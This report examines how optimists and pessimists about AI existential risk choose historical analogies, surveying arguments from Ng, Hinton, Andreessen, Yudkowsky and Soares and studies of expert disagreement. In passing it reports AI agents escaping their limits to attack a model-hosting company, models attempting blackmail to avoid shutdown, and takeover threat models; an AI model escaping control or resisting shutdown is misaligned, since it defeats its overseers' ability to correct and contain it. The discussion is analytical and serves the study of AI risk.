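# How the choice of historical analogy follows prior views on AI risk

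## What does it mean to argue about AI risk from history?

Arguments about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often rest on comparisons with the past. Some people compare AI with electricity or the pocket calculator, and others with the atomic bomb or the effect of humans on other apes. People mostly choose precedents that turned out the way they expect or fear AI will.

People judge AI risk by older cases that seem close enough because they have no direct record of machines cleverer than people and no laws that predict how such machines would behave. Some new dangers can be judged by calculation instead. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos asked whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. They had no precedent, so they calculated. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk about fears of AI, recounts that they trusted the answer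 because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. For AI, Dong's *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC in September 2026 that the risk is very hard to estimate because humans have never made anything that might be smarter than themselves.

Which historical analogy counts as close depends on how one describes the machine. Take an AI system that writes software, answers questions and plans its own work. One can describe it as a new calculator, which does some mental work faster than people do, has no purposes beyond those its user gives it, and stays on the desk. Calculators worried teachers for a while, and then schools adapted. Someone who accepts this description will forecast a period of adjustment, some lost skills and more work done per hour. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, formerly head of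 AI at Meta, takes roughly this view in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026): "It's just another set of tools that makes us more efficient."

One can also describe the same system as the first of a cleverer species. Humans wanted land and timber, and they were better than gorillas at getting what they wanted. They never set out to ruin the gorillas' prospects, but gorillas now live where humans let them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the human version of this predicament the gorilla problem. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) describes an interview in which Hinton similarly speaks of "creating alien beings". Someone who accepts this description will forecast a loss of control, perhaps a permanent one, which has almost nothing in common with the earlier forecast.

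The outcome in dispute is existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as quoted in the magazine *Skeptic*, also includes anything that would permanently and drastically destroy the potential of intelligent life from Earth. That would include a future where people survive but have no say in what happens.

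*AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020) describes how AI could bring this about. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle the full range of tasks a human mind can.) In Ngo's account, people build systems much better than themselves at understanding the world. The systems act on their own and pursue large, long-term goals, because many kinds of training reward goal-directed behavior. Ngo expects those goals to differ from what people want, since human desires are complicated and the tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate. Humans control the planet because they can coordinate large societies and use advanced technology. Once AI systems are better at both, control passes to them, even if they have no malice toward people. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, quotes Hinton as saying that an AI which saw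 people as an obstacle "could easily get rid of us".

As of December 2026, nobody has built superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. The debate centers on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and which companies increasingly run as agents that carry out long tasks on their own. Newport (2026) points out in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that millions of software developers use such agents every day. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their limits and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Yoshua Bengio, another founder of the field, said in September that recent incidents showed AI planning over days or weeks. Hinton thinks AI will soon be able to develop its own successor without human help.

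### What an optimist believes

In this report, an optimist is anyone who gives a low probability to catastrophe from AI, for whatever reason, and a pessimist is anyone who gives it a substantial probability. Hinton is a pessimist because, as Constantin reports, he gives human extinction from AI a probability of 10% to 20% over the next few decades, though he also thinks people could do much to prevent it. In ordinary debate, "optimist" covers at least three separate beliefs, and a precedent that supports one may be useless for the others.

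Some optimists believe that AI will stay limited. Newport, a computer scientist, argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine or whether one is possible, and that making language models larger will not be nearly enough. His optimism concerns only extinction. He calls OpenAI's experiments reckless and expects more "cyber mayhem" if the companies carry on as they are. LeCun also expects human-level AI to take "quite a while". This belief depends heavily on what the machines can do, so each new model is a test of it.

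Others believe that AI will stay controllable even if it becomes very capable. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) give the best-known statement of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and they object to treating it as "akin to a separate species". They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term does not mean minor. In a later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they distinguish control from alignment. Alignment means giving an AI system goals that match what people want. Control can instead rely on external limits that the system cannot remove by improving its own design, and they think control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

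It is easy to run these two beliefs together. Narayanan and Kapoor noticed that interest in their essay surged after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025 and the model disappointed many people. They found this strange. Their case rests on the slow spread of technology through society and on controls at the point of use, so a weak model should not have won them converts, and a strong one should not lose them any. (They do also regard superintelligence, as people usually conceive it, as an incoherent idea, so the separation is not perfect in their own case.)

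In 2023 Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose argued that AI is easy to control. *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* replies that AI could still take over even if there were an easy technical solution, because competing companies and states might not use it or might fail to coordinate on using it. A precedent in which engineers mastered a dangerous machine is therefore weak evidence that rivals in a hurry will take the same care.

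The third belief is that the benefits of AI outweigh its dangers, which someone can hold without thinking the dangers are small. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. The condition is, roughly, the mortality of everyone now alive. He adopts a person-affecting stance, which here means counting only what happens to people who already exist, and finds that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting". In the online discussion of the paper, he added that he would not defend this stance as the correct one, all things considered. Häggström was not satisfied by this, and in *Full speed ahead* he calls the paper's case for haste abhorrent under present circumstances.

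A person could accept Bostrom's argument, put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, and still want AI sooner. This person is a pessimist by the definition above. Stories about the benefits of past inventions might strengthen the case for going ahead without changing the 20% estimate.

### Ways to use a past case

People who bring up a precedent may be doing any of four things with it, and they seldom announce which.

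The least demanding use of a past case is illustration, where the case only makes a claim easier to grasp. In the series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) gives a line for when he has two sentences to explain AI risk: "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans." He adds that this is "very far from airtight logic". Listing the differences between chimpanzees and engineers would not refute him, because his argument was never meant to depend on the line.

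An analogical argument does carry weight. It infers that AI, the target, will share a further feature with a known past case, the source, because the two are alike in other ways. Grace, Young and Hart (2024), in *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, lay out the chimpanzee comparison in this form:

1. Humans dominate other animals mainly because humans have superior cognitive abilities.
2. So if another "species" with still better cognitive abilities appears, humans will lose control over the future.
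3. AI will become that species.

A disanalogy is a difference between source and target that bears on the conclusion, and the same page lists several objections that could supply one. Intelligence does not seem to bring dominance in general, since elephants are far more intelligent than moths but have not dominated them in any obvious sense. Human dominance may owe more to culture, the ability to store and pass on what others have learned, than to the power of individual brains. The calculator is another counterexample, since it is better than any human at arithmetic but does not dominate anyone. This last objection shows that "cognitive abilities" is too loose a phrase for the first step, but not that AI resembles a calculator in the abilities that matter, such as planning, persuasion and the use of tools.

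A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a set of past cases. LeCun appeals to one when he says that AI researchers have a long history of expecting machines to overtake human intelligence too soon, and that people should discount today's forecasts accordingly. One premature forecast would prove little, so supporting the argument takes many forecasts and a fair count of how they turned out.

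A possibility proof is a single case showing that something can happen, without showing how often it does. The Idle Words talk identifies one at the base of Bostrom's reasoning: thinking minds exist, so matter can think. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026), an essay on the risks of superintelligence, opens with another, the 1954 American bomb test Castle Bravo. The designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15. The test shows that experts can badly misjudge a technology they made, so the builders of AI might too, but it doesn't show how likely that is.

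The same precedent can be used in several of these ways. Carlsmith uses the chimpanzee as an illustration, and Grace and colleagues set it out as an analogical argument. In 2015 Bostrom asked why the chimpanzees had not flicked humanity's off switch. This comes closer to a possibility proof, because the example shows that one species can end up unable to stop another. The point about elephants and moths weakens the analogical argument but not the possibility proof. In public statements, it is often unclear which use is meant. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group, published a sentence, quoted in *Noema*, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". A reader could take this as a remark about priorities only, or as a claim that AI resembles a virus or a bomb.

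A base rate depends on a reference class, the set of past cases to which someone assigns a new case in order to predict it. Narayanan and Kapoor assign AI to the class of powerful general-purpose technologies, none of which has wiped out humanity. If the class is instead "arrivals of a much more capable species", the record for the less capable species is considerably worse. *AI is not normal technology* disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's choice. It accepts that the effects of AI may well arrive gradually at first, but argues that this doesn't put AI in the same class as earlier technologies. Both sides can count the cases in their own class correctly and still disagree about which class to use.

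People also start with different priors, meaning the probabilities they give a claim before considering a new piece of evidence. Suppose two people agree that some precedent should double the odds of catastrophe. One goes from 1% to just under 2%, and the other goes from 20% to about 33%. They drew the same lesson from the precedent, but the gap between them grew from 19 percentage points to about 31. So people can still disagree after considering the same history, even if nobody has misread it.

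### Why opinions and comparisons go together

There are three explanations for why optimists and pessimists favor different precedents. All three predict this pattern, so we can't use it alone to choose between them. They make different predictions about what happens when something changes.

Perhaps the analogy produces the opinion. A person hears that AI is a tool or an alien and applies their beliefs about tools or aliens to it. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, thinks both camps use terms for AI that "actively distort our cognitive understanding". The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a survey of metaphors in AI policy, traces their influence from what engineers try to build to how judges rule. For instance, officials who regard AI systems as "products" will tend to apply product-safety law, which may miss risks that arise during development. If this explanation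 is right, a new analogy should change people's minds about the risk even if they learn nothing new about AI.

People may instead choose analogies that fit the opinions they already hold. The Institute for Law & AI counts 55 analogies for AI, including a brain, a slave, a nuclear weapon and the new electricity. Its examples from the courts show how opinions can guide the choice. Artists who sued the makers of image generators described the programs as sophisticated collage tools that store compressed copies of other people's pictures. Some on the other side compared the programs to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture. It seems unlikely that the collage analogy led the artists to sue. If opinions about AI risk work the same way, a person whose favorite precedent is discredited will keep the opinion and find another precedent.

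The choice of analogy and the opinion about risk may instead both follow from an underlying picture of what AI is and how it works. Someone who sees AI as software limited by the institutions around it will find electricity an apt comparison and catastrophe improbable, while someone who sees it as an agent with its own goals will find a rival species apt and catastrophe plausible. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their dispute with people who expect superintelligence soon in this way, as one between worldviews whose assumptions, vocabulary, readings of the evidence and predictions reinforce one another. Consistent with this account, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) found in *Why They Disagree* that opposing speakers on AI risk differed mainly over causes and forecasts, and seldom over present facts. If the account is right, a new comparison should do little by itself to change someone's opinion,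 but evidence about how AI systems behave could change the opinion and the preferred analogy together.

The three can also mix. A student might get their first idea of AI from a vivid comparison, form an opinion based on it, and spend the next ten years collecting precedents that support that opinion.

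## Which precedents do optimists and pessimists cite, and what for?

Each well-known comparison has a prominent proponent, who usually applied one feature of the historical case to AI and drew a fairly narrow conclusion from it. People who remember the precedent tend to forget that conclusion.

### Electricity, calculators and old panics

Andrew Ng made electricity the standard optimistic comparison. He had founded Google's deep-learning project, Google Brain, and in 2017 he was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In insideHPC's *Andrew Ng on why Artificial Intelligence is the New Electricity* (2017), he explicitly draws an analogy with electricity, which changed farming, transport, communication and manufacturing. He thought AI was now good enough to change many industries too. This conclusion is about how widely people will use AI, so even someone who expects AI to kill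 everyone could agree with it.

Ng used another comparison to dismiss the fear of catastrophe, telling an audience at Stanford's business school that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about "overpopulation on the planet Mars". According to Lynch (2017), he argued that AI was still "extremely limited" next to human intelligence and that he saw no clear path to a sentient machine, which might take hundreds or thousands of years. The first reason is less convincing now. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, reports that in May 2026 an AI proved one of Paul Erdős's theorems using a branch of mathematics that nobody had thought to apply. In 2017, Ng was seriously worried about the number of jobs that AI would take, which he thought the talk of evil robots was covering up.

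Others have used the electricity analogy to support stronger claims than Ng did. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) ranks AI alongside or above electricity and microchips, and Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity among the "normal" technologies that people can control. The differences between electricity and AI matter more when the conclusion is about control. Engineers understood electric current well when they wired people's homes, but researchers only partly understand how large neural networks work inside. Current also has no goals, while companies now build AI systems that plan and use tools.

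The calculator usually comes up in arguments about schools. In January 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman answered worries about cheating by saying that schools had adapted to calculators and changed what they tested, though he added that ChatGPT was a more extreme case. His comparison supports the modest claim that an institution can adjust to a machine that does the exercises it assigns.

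The history of machine arithmetic shows that a correct prediction about lost jobs can leave out most of a technology's effects. *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* recounts that "computer" was a job title from the 1700s on, often held by women. Electronic machines eventually took over the job, although NASA still needed human computers until the 1960s. Someone in 1950 could have correctly predicted what would happen to the human computers and still missed nearly all the other ways the machines would change working life.

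Andreessen also makes the best-known argument from past panics. He writes that every new technology that mattered, from electric lighting to cars, radio and the internet, set off a moral panic, in which people became convinced that it would destroy society. He thinks the present fear of AI is another. But he grants that many technologies did cause harm, and that a panic doesn't prove there is nothing to worry about, so he needs a separate reason to think AI is safe. He argues that AI has no goals because it isn't alive, and that it will not come alive "any more than your toaster will".

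In his marginal notes on Andreessen's essay, the literary scholar Alan Jacobs points out that Andreessen promised every child an AI tutor of infinite patience and compassion a few pages before comparing AI to a toaster. Jacobs also asks whether anyone has ever correctly predicted harm from a technology and, if so, why those people are missing from the archive of false alarms that Andreessen relies on.

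Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, gives a scholarly account of such alarms. Amy Orben is a psychologist, and her subject is children and media, not AI. She begins with Mary Preston, an American pediatrician who studied hundreds of children aged 6 to 16 and concluded in 1941 that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the movies. People had worried about novels in much the same way in the eighteenth century, and they went on to worry about comic books, television, video games and smartphones. (The printing press, which the economist Tyler Cowen chose as his precedent for AI in 2023, is an older relative of these cases.)

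Orben describes a cycle with four stages. A new technology becomes popular, and people blame it for some trouble that already worries them, such as teenage violence. Politicians take up the worry and turn to scientists for answers. The scientists have no theory left over from the last technology, so they start again by asking the crudest question, whether the technology as a whole harms children in general. Before they get to anything more useful, a newer technology arrives and people start worrying about that instead.

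A pessimist could cite Orben's paper as readily as an optimist could. If Orben is right about the last stage, people stopped worrying about each technology because a newer one had come along, not because of evidence, so the fading of an alarm is only weak evidence that the alarm was mistaken. She also thinks it is "just a matter of time" before somebody invents a harmful technology, and she wants faster research so that society can catch it early. She draws on David Collingridge's argument that by the time a technology's bad effects are obvious, society has built so much around it that controlling it is slow and expensive.

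### Nuclear war and pandemics

Geoffrey Hinton compared AI with nuclear weapons in May 2023, soon after leaving Google. This is the most frightening of the pessimists' precedents, but it gave him some hope for diplomacy. "If there's a nuclear war, we all lose," he told CNN, according to BigDATAwire (2023), and he thought everyone would also lose if machines took over. He concluded that the United States and China should be able to agree on limits. He made the same point to PBS.

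Hinton's hope was qualified. He had refused to sign a letter calling for a pause in AI research because he expected Chinese researchers to carry on and thought it very hard to check whether anyone had stopped. The nuclear precedent is weakest on verification. Inspectors can look for enriched uranium and plutonium, which are difficult to make, but a trained AI model is a file that anyone who has it can copy. However, the advanced chips used to train the largest models come from only a few suppliers.

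The Center for AI Safety released its statement on extinction later in May 2023. Fortune (2023) reports that Hinton topped the list of hundreds of experts who signed it. Taken literally, the 22-word statement only ranks AI beside pandemics and nuclear war as a priority.

Altman signed too, four months after he had brought up the calculator. The two positions are consistent, because in January he was talking about homework and in May about machines that nobody had built yet. His case suggests that the choice of precedent depends partly on the question someone is answering, not only on how dangerous they think AI is.

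Some pessimists claim that AI would behave like a disease. Carlsmith has compared it to an engineered virus that becomes harder to contain the longer it is loose. In this comparison, escape and growth both carry over to AI, and they support the conclusion that people must act early. The agents that got past OpenAI's limits in the summer of 2026 are an example of escape. The comparison also depends on growth, because a virus that gets out but doesn't multiply causes no pandemic.

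Hinton still uses nuclear comparisons, and in 2026 he warned of an AI "Chernobyl". According to Lichtenberg, someone asked Hinton how he compared with J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Manhattan Project and came to regret the bomb. Hinton replied that Oppenheimer never won the Nobel Prize in physics. Andreessen also invokes Oppenheimer, quoting the mathematician John von Neumann's gibe that some people "confess guilt to claim credit for the sin". He suggests that AI researchers who say their own work frightens them are boasting about its importance.

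### Apes, tiger cubs and toads

Stuart Russell set out the gorilla problem, the loss of power to a more capable species, in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He treats it as a problem for engineers to solve, and proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore defer to them.

*Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023) raises an objection that doesn't depend on what made humans dominant. It accepts that somebody will undoubtedly build an AI that is an individual creature with its own goals eventually, but not that all or even most strong AIs will be like this. Intelligence and agency evolved together in humans, but engineers may be able to separate them. A pessimist can answer that a single such creature might be enough. Whether it would be depends on how much stronger it is than the other AI systems around it. The gorilla analogy doesn't help answer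 that, because gorillas never had humans under their control to help them.

The same essay roughly estimates how long people and machines would have different strengths, with neither dominating the other. Suppose the hardest human skill takes *X* orders of magnitude more computing power to match than the easiest. If computing power grows only at the pace of Moore's law, doubling about every two years, a tenfold increase takes about seven years. The period would then last about 7*X* years, or about 21 years for a gap of three orders of magnitude. But for years developers have roughly quadrupled the computing power behind their largest models annually, which gives a tenfold increase in about 1.7 years. At that rate, the same period would last about five years.

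In April 2025 Hinton told CBS News that people are like the owner of a "really cute tiger cub". The cub is harmless now, but it will grow stronger than its owner, who can't be sure how it will behave then. He introduced this as the best way to understand the situation "emotionally", so it is an illustration. Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* quotes him calling his estimate of the risk "a wild guess". For signs of how AI might turn out, he has pointed to the behavior of actual systems. According to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), he cited models that had tried to blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down.

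Pessimists also compare AI to invasive species, which multiply on their own. Australian officials released cane toads in Queensland in 1935 to eat the beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads did little to control the beetles, bred quickly and spread across the north of the country, where they poison native predators that try to eat them. Pessimists conclude from such cases that people can introduce something for a useful purpose and soon be unable to remove it, even if it isn't hostile. This precedent relies on AI being able to multiply and find what it needs without help. It doesn't require AI to become smarter than humans, since the toads were much less intelligent than the people who released them.

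Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, base much of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on a different biological case, human evolution. Lawfare quotes their thesis that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die." Soares also used the evolution analogy on the podcast Clearer Thinking, when the host asked why people shouldn't take comfort from chatbots that seem to be trying to help.

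Natural selection favored whatever passed on genes. It gave early humans a taste for sweet food, which led them to calories, and a desire for sex, which led to children. Modern people kept both desires but invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. Training an AI similarly favors whatever scores well, so it could produce a system whose desires match its makers' aims only under the conditions of training. Soares isn't reassured by a helpful chatbot, because he would expect to see one whether or not its desires still matched those aims outside training. He expects a powerful AI that doesn't care about people to use the world's resources for its own ends, killing people as a side effect.

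Quintin Pope thinks the parallel between evolution and AI training fails. In his view, each person learns throughout life from their own rewards and mistakes, so people today are a fresh training run on different data, not humans who were trained in the ancestral world and then moved into the modern one. A difference in behavior between two training runs doesn't show that one trained system will change its behavior when its surroundings change. If Pope is right, evolution still shows that a process can shape a mind without giving it the goal the process selected for, but it is a poor guide to how often this will happen with AI.

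In May 2026 Hinton used apes in another way. According to Lichtenberg, he thinks millions of years of competition between warring bands of chimps made humans loyal to their own group and nasty to others. He compares the bands to AI companies and their products, and thinks the race between the companies could similarly produce machines that "aren't nice beings towards us". Hinton wants the companies to make many varied attempts at better beings instead of each rushing, as they do now, to build the cleverest one.

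The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejected the premise a few days later. He wrote that researchers are not creating beings, only "interactive fiction" trained to predict the language of real ones. Marcus may well be right that these systems have no inner experience, but an AI would not need it to pursue a goal or resist being switched off, so the danger Hinton describes could remain.

### Comparisons that break the pattern

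Andreessen, an optimist, cites several precedents that one would expect from pessimists. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he presents nuclear power as a good technology that fear held back. He recalls that President Nixon called in 1973 for 1,000 nuclear power plants by 2000. America did not build them, and Andreessen blames the precautionary principle, the rule that one should hold back a technology until its makers have shown it to be safe. He calls the result "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in my lifetime", and he uses the example to argue that too much caution about AI would also do harm. He also cites pandemics as a problem that people solved by inventing vaccines, and in his earlier essay he credits nuclear weapons with preventing a third world war.

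Pessimists cite the Industrial Revolution too. When Hinton won the Nobel Prize in October 2024, he said that AI would be comparable to it, except that machines would exceed people in intellect rather than strength. An optimist could use the same comparison to predict prosperity. Hinton uses the precedent to convey the size of the change, but he bases his view of the danger on machines exceeding people in intellect.

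Geoffrey Hinton also makes a hopeful comparison. In August 2025 he proposed that companies give AI "maternal instincts", because a baby's control over its mother is the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. The example supports the optimists by showing that such control is possible, though Hinton himself thinks human extinction is quite possible. It is not much of a plan yet, since evolution produced those instincts and nobody has shown how to build them into a machine.

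The companies also cite precedents for government action. In spring 2026 OpenAI published a 13-page policy paper on superintelligence. According to Lichtenberg, the company called the technology so transformative that it would require something like a New Deal, the US program of public works and reforms during the Great Depression. This comparison concerns the response to AI, and it supports large public programs whether AI brings mass unemployment or sudden wealth.

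### Tools and things that act by themselves

Matthijs Maas sorts the 55 analogies in his survey for the Institute for Law & AI into five groups: what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what people use it for, and what side effects it has. The usual division into reassuring and alarming precedents is therefore only one way to arrange them. He also notes what each analogy draws policymakers' attention to. For nuclear weapons, he lists geopolitics, races between states and the spread of the technology to more countries. Catastrophic risk is a separate entry, so for policymakers the nuclear analogy mainly suggests rivalry between states. For electricity, he lists uses across the whole economy and effects on inequality.

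Few of the 55 analogies Maas lists are historical precedents. Most are descriptions, such as "black box", "agent" or "tool", and the list includes neither calculators nor invasive species. But many of the precedents rest on such descriptions. Maas notes that calling AI a "tool" draws attention to reliability and engineering, because nobody has a special relationship with a tool. Andreessen's toaster comparison and LeCun's phrase "set of tools" both start from that description.

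Most of the optimists' precedents are things that people operate. Electric lights, calculators and radios do nothing until someone switches them on, and their effects depend on what people do with them. Many of the pessimists' precedents, such as viruses, toads, tigers and rival species, spread or act by themselves. The main exception is the nuclear bomb, which stays where people put it but is cited for the scale of the damage. Yudkowsky and Soares also write about nuclear reactors and space probes, machines that can fail too fast or too far away for anyone to repair.

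This division is not the same as the one between safe and dangerous, since dogs act by themselves and living with them has mostly gone well for people. In the optimists' precedents, someone stays in control, and the two sides disagree about whether that will be true of AI. An AI agent that writes software doesn't fit neatly into either list. As with any tool, a developer starts it, sets its task and can usually stop it, but it chooses its own steps for hours in between.

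## Do opinions choose the analogies, or analogies the opinions?

The examples so far come from prominent people, some of whom are prominent partly because of their comparisons. Less famous optimists and pessimists may follow the pattern less closely. Counting the historical analogies each camp uses would test this, but nobody appears to have published such a count. Better evidence exists about what else divides the camps, and scholars of foreign policy have long argued about whether leaders learn from history or only cite it to support views they already hold.

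### Where the experts' arguments part

Koçak and colleagues tried to find exactly where optimists and pessimists about AI diverge. They used the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, except for two that were unavailable. The episodes, from April 2018 to March 2026, are long interviews with researchers, executives and others. Language models summarized what each guest said about the effects of AI, then broke the summaries into 1,943 conclusions and the premises behind them. Two models did each step separately, and a third compared their work and produced the final version. The models also added premises the guests had left unsaid, and sorted the premises into facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgments. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the resulting arguments, and both accepted 196 without reservation.

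The models then paired the optimistic conclusions on a topic with the pessimistic ones and checked whether one person could hold both. If not, they looked for the premises that clashed. They also separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if the speakers settled a root disagreement. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the 9,182 pairs on extinction but only 37% of the 2,358 pairs on jobs, so many people who sound opposed about jobs could accept each other's conclusions.

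The two sides seldom disagreed about facts. In the pairs that disagreed about jobs, facts made up 34% of the premises but only 7.5% of the root disagreements, while forecasts made up 19% and 47.8%. On extinction, facts made up 19% of the root disagreements, about half their share of the premises, and claims about causes were the largest group at 40%. Facts here include claims about the past as well as the present, so it seems that guests who disagreed about jobs mostly accepted the same history of work and disagreed about whether it would continue.

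The guests appealed to history most openly when discussing jobs, though someone can be optimistic about jobs and still fear catastrophe. Eight speakers made ten optimistic arguments that relied on the record of new jobs making up for lost ones. A more common optimistic argument, made by 17 speakers, was that AI would take over routine tasks and leave people with better work. Koçak and colleagues sum up the dispute as one between continuity and rupture, with pessimists saying that the pattern will break because AI can do mental work. However, only two of the pessimistic arguments in their catalog are direct challenges to the historical pattern. More of them are about the gains going to a few people, or schools and governments adapting too slowly, both of which could happen even if new jobs do eventually appear.

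Analogies are hard to see in these results because the researchers did not treat them as a type of premise. When the models labeled one disagreement "analogical", the researchers reclassified it as causal. But one of the pairs they describe in detail involves rival analogies. Yann LeCun compared AI to the turbojet, which engineers made safe by refining it for decades without any general theory of safety. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently, compared trying to do so to building a perpetual motion machine. The models classified this disagreement as depending on a forecast of whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace. If the two men agreed on that forecast, they would have little reason to argue about the analogies.

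LeCun and Yampolskiy also fundamentally disagreed about history. LeCun said that countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs. Yampolskiy's position is that an existential catastrophe allows no second chance, so a record of recovering from mistakes doesn't apply. Both positions are consistent with the past countermeasures having worked.

All this suggests that analogies follow logically from a view of how AI will develop, but it doesn't show which came first. Koçak and colleagues point out that they analyzed expressed reasoning, which may differ from the private reasoning that produced an opinion. The transcript would be the same whether LeCun thought about turbojets first and concluded that AI would improve gradually, or found the talk of doom implausible for some other reason and thought of turbojets when an interviewer asked.

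### Tools and agents

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey about what people think AI is. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of catastrophe from AI.) Severin Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning and got 111 responses, about two-thirds of them from academics. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, and their answers fell into two clusters. People who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think we can always turn AIs off and that talk of catastrophic risk is overstated. People who expected advanced AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to think researchers should worry about catastrophe.

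Field calls these worldviews "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent", and describes the first as comparing AI with other software and the second as comparing it with a species. This is close to the division between things that people operate and things that act by themselves. But none of the nine statements contains a comparison, so the comparisons are Field's interpretation. The worldviews also overlap more than their names suggest. About 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

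The respondents who knew least about AI safety research were the least concerned, and Field suggests that unfamiliarity may explain some of the doubt about the risk. The correlations are fairly weak, though, and causation could run the other way, since someone who finds the danger plausible has more reason to read about it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample also came from the fellowship program that funded the survey.

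In a small experiment within the survey, each respondent read one of four randomly assigned passages and then rated the statements again. None of the passages had a significant effect on the ratings. One was Stuart Russell's summary of the fears about alignment, another was a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and a third was an ordinary news article about AI. The fourth came from Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which was the closest to an argument from precedent because it warns about technology but focuses on inventions other than AI.

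If reading about other technologies doesn't change experts' minds, that is evidence against the idea that analogies produce opinions. But only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, or about 22 per passage. A simple comparison of two groups that small can reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a swing of about 40 percentage points on a yes-or-no question. Field collected ratings before and after the reading, which makes the test more sensitive than that, but it could still easily have missed a modest effect.

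### What a count would need

*From tools to thieves* (2025), a large study of the metaphors people offer for AI, is probably the nearest thing to a count of analogies. The researchers asked for metaphors because these can reveal views that people find hard to put into words, which treats views as the source of metaphors. They also cite decades of psychological research in which metaphors changed people's behavior without their noticing, so the influence could run both ways. But the study concerns how the public sees AI in general and can't show which precedents optimists and pessimists about catastrophe prefer.

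*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews how writers on AI policy compare AI to nuclear technology. They often discuss the differences as well as the similarities, and some use the comparison mainly to learn what not to do. The philosopher Toby Ord, for instance, studied security breaches in the Manhattan Project and warned against putting off AI safety work in the belief that a project can keep its secrets. An analogy like this could change someone's mind about a plan without changing their estimate of the risk, so a study that recorded only the estimate would miss the effect.

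Someone could do a proper count using the podcast arguments that Koçak and colleagues have made available. The count should record who brings up a comparison without prompting and what conclusion they draw from it. One optimistic argument in the catalog rejects the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons, and a search for "nuclear" would wrongly count it as a case of an optimist relying on that precedent. Even a careful count would show only how strong the pattern is, since all three explanations predict it.

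### Munich, Vietnam and Korea

The evidence on cause and effect comes mostly from studies of war. In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich showed that a past case can change a recommendation even when the resemblance is trivial. He had 42 political science students read about an imaginary international crisis and recommend a response. The versions they read contained irrelevant details that recalled different wars, such as refugees fleeing in boxcars, as in the Second World War, or in small boats, as in Vietnam. Students who read the version that recalled the Second World War favored stronger intervention.

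In two related studies, Gilovich asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate imaginary players. They gave higher ratings to players whose descriptions included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position. The coaches were presumably good judges of football players, so expertise doesn't necessarily protect people from a misleading comparison. But the studies were small, and none of the participants had an opinion to defend, whereas Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton have been thinking about neural networks for decades.

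Unusual cases may be especially influential. In the experiments in *The least likely of times* (2005), people asked to recall an example of some kind of event tended to recall an untypical one, and then made extreme forecasts of how they would feel about a similar event in the future. People asked for an untypical example recalled equally odd cases but made less extreme forecasts, presumably because they knew not to rely on those cases. Forecasting one's own feelings is very different from forecasting AI, but the result suggests that a memorable disaster could distort a forecast even if the forecaster has no wish to defend an opinion, and that a reminder of how unusual the disaster was might reduce the distortion.

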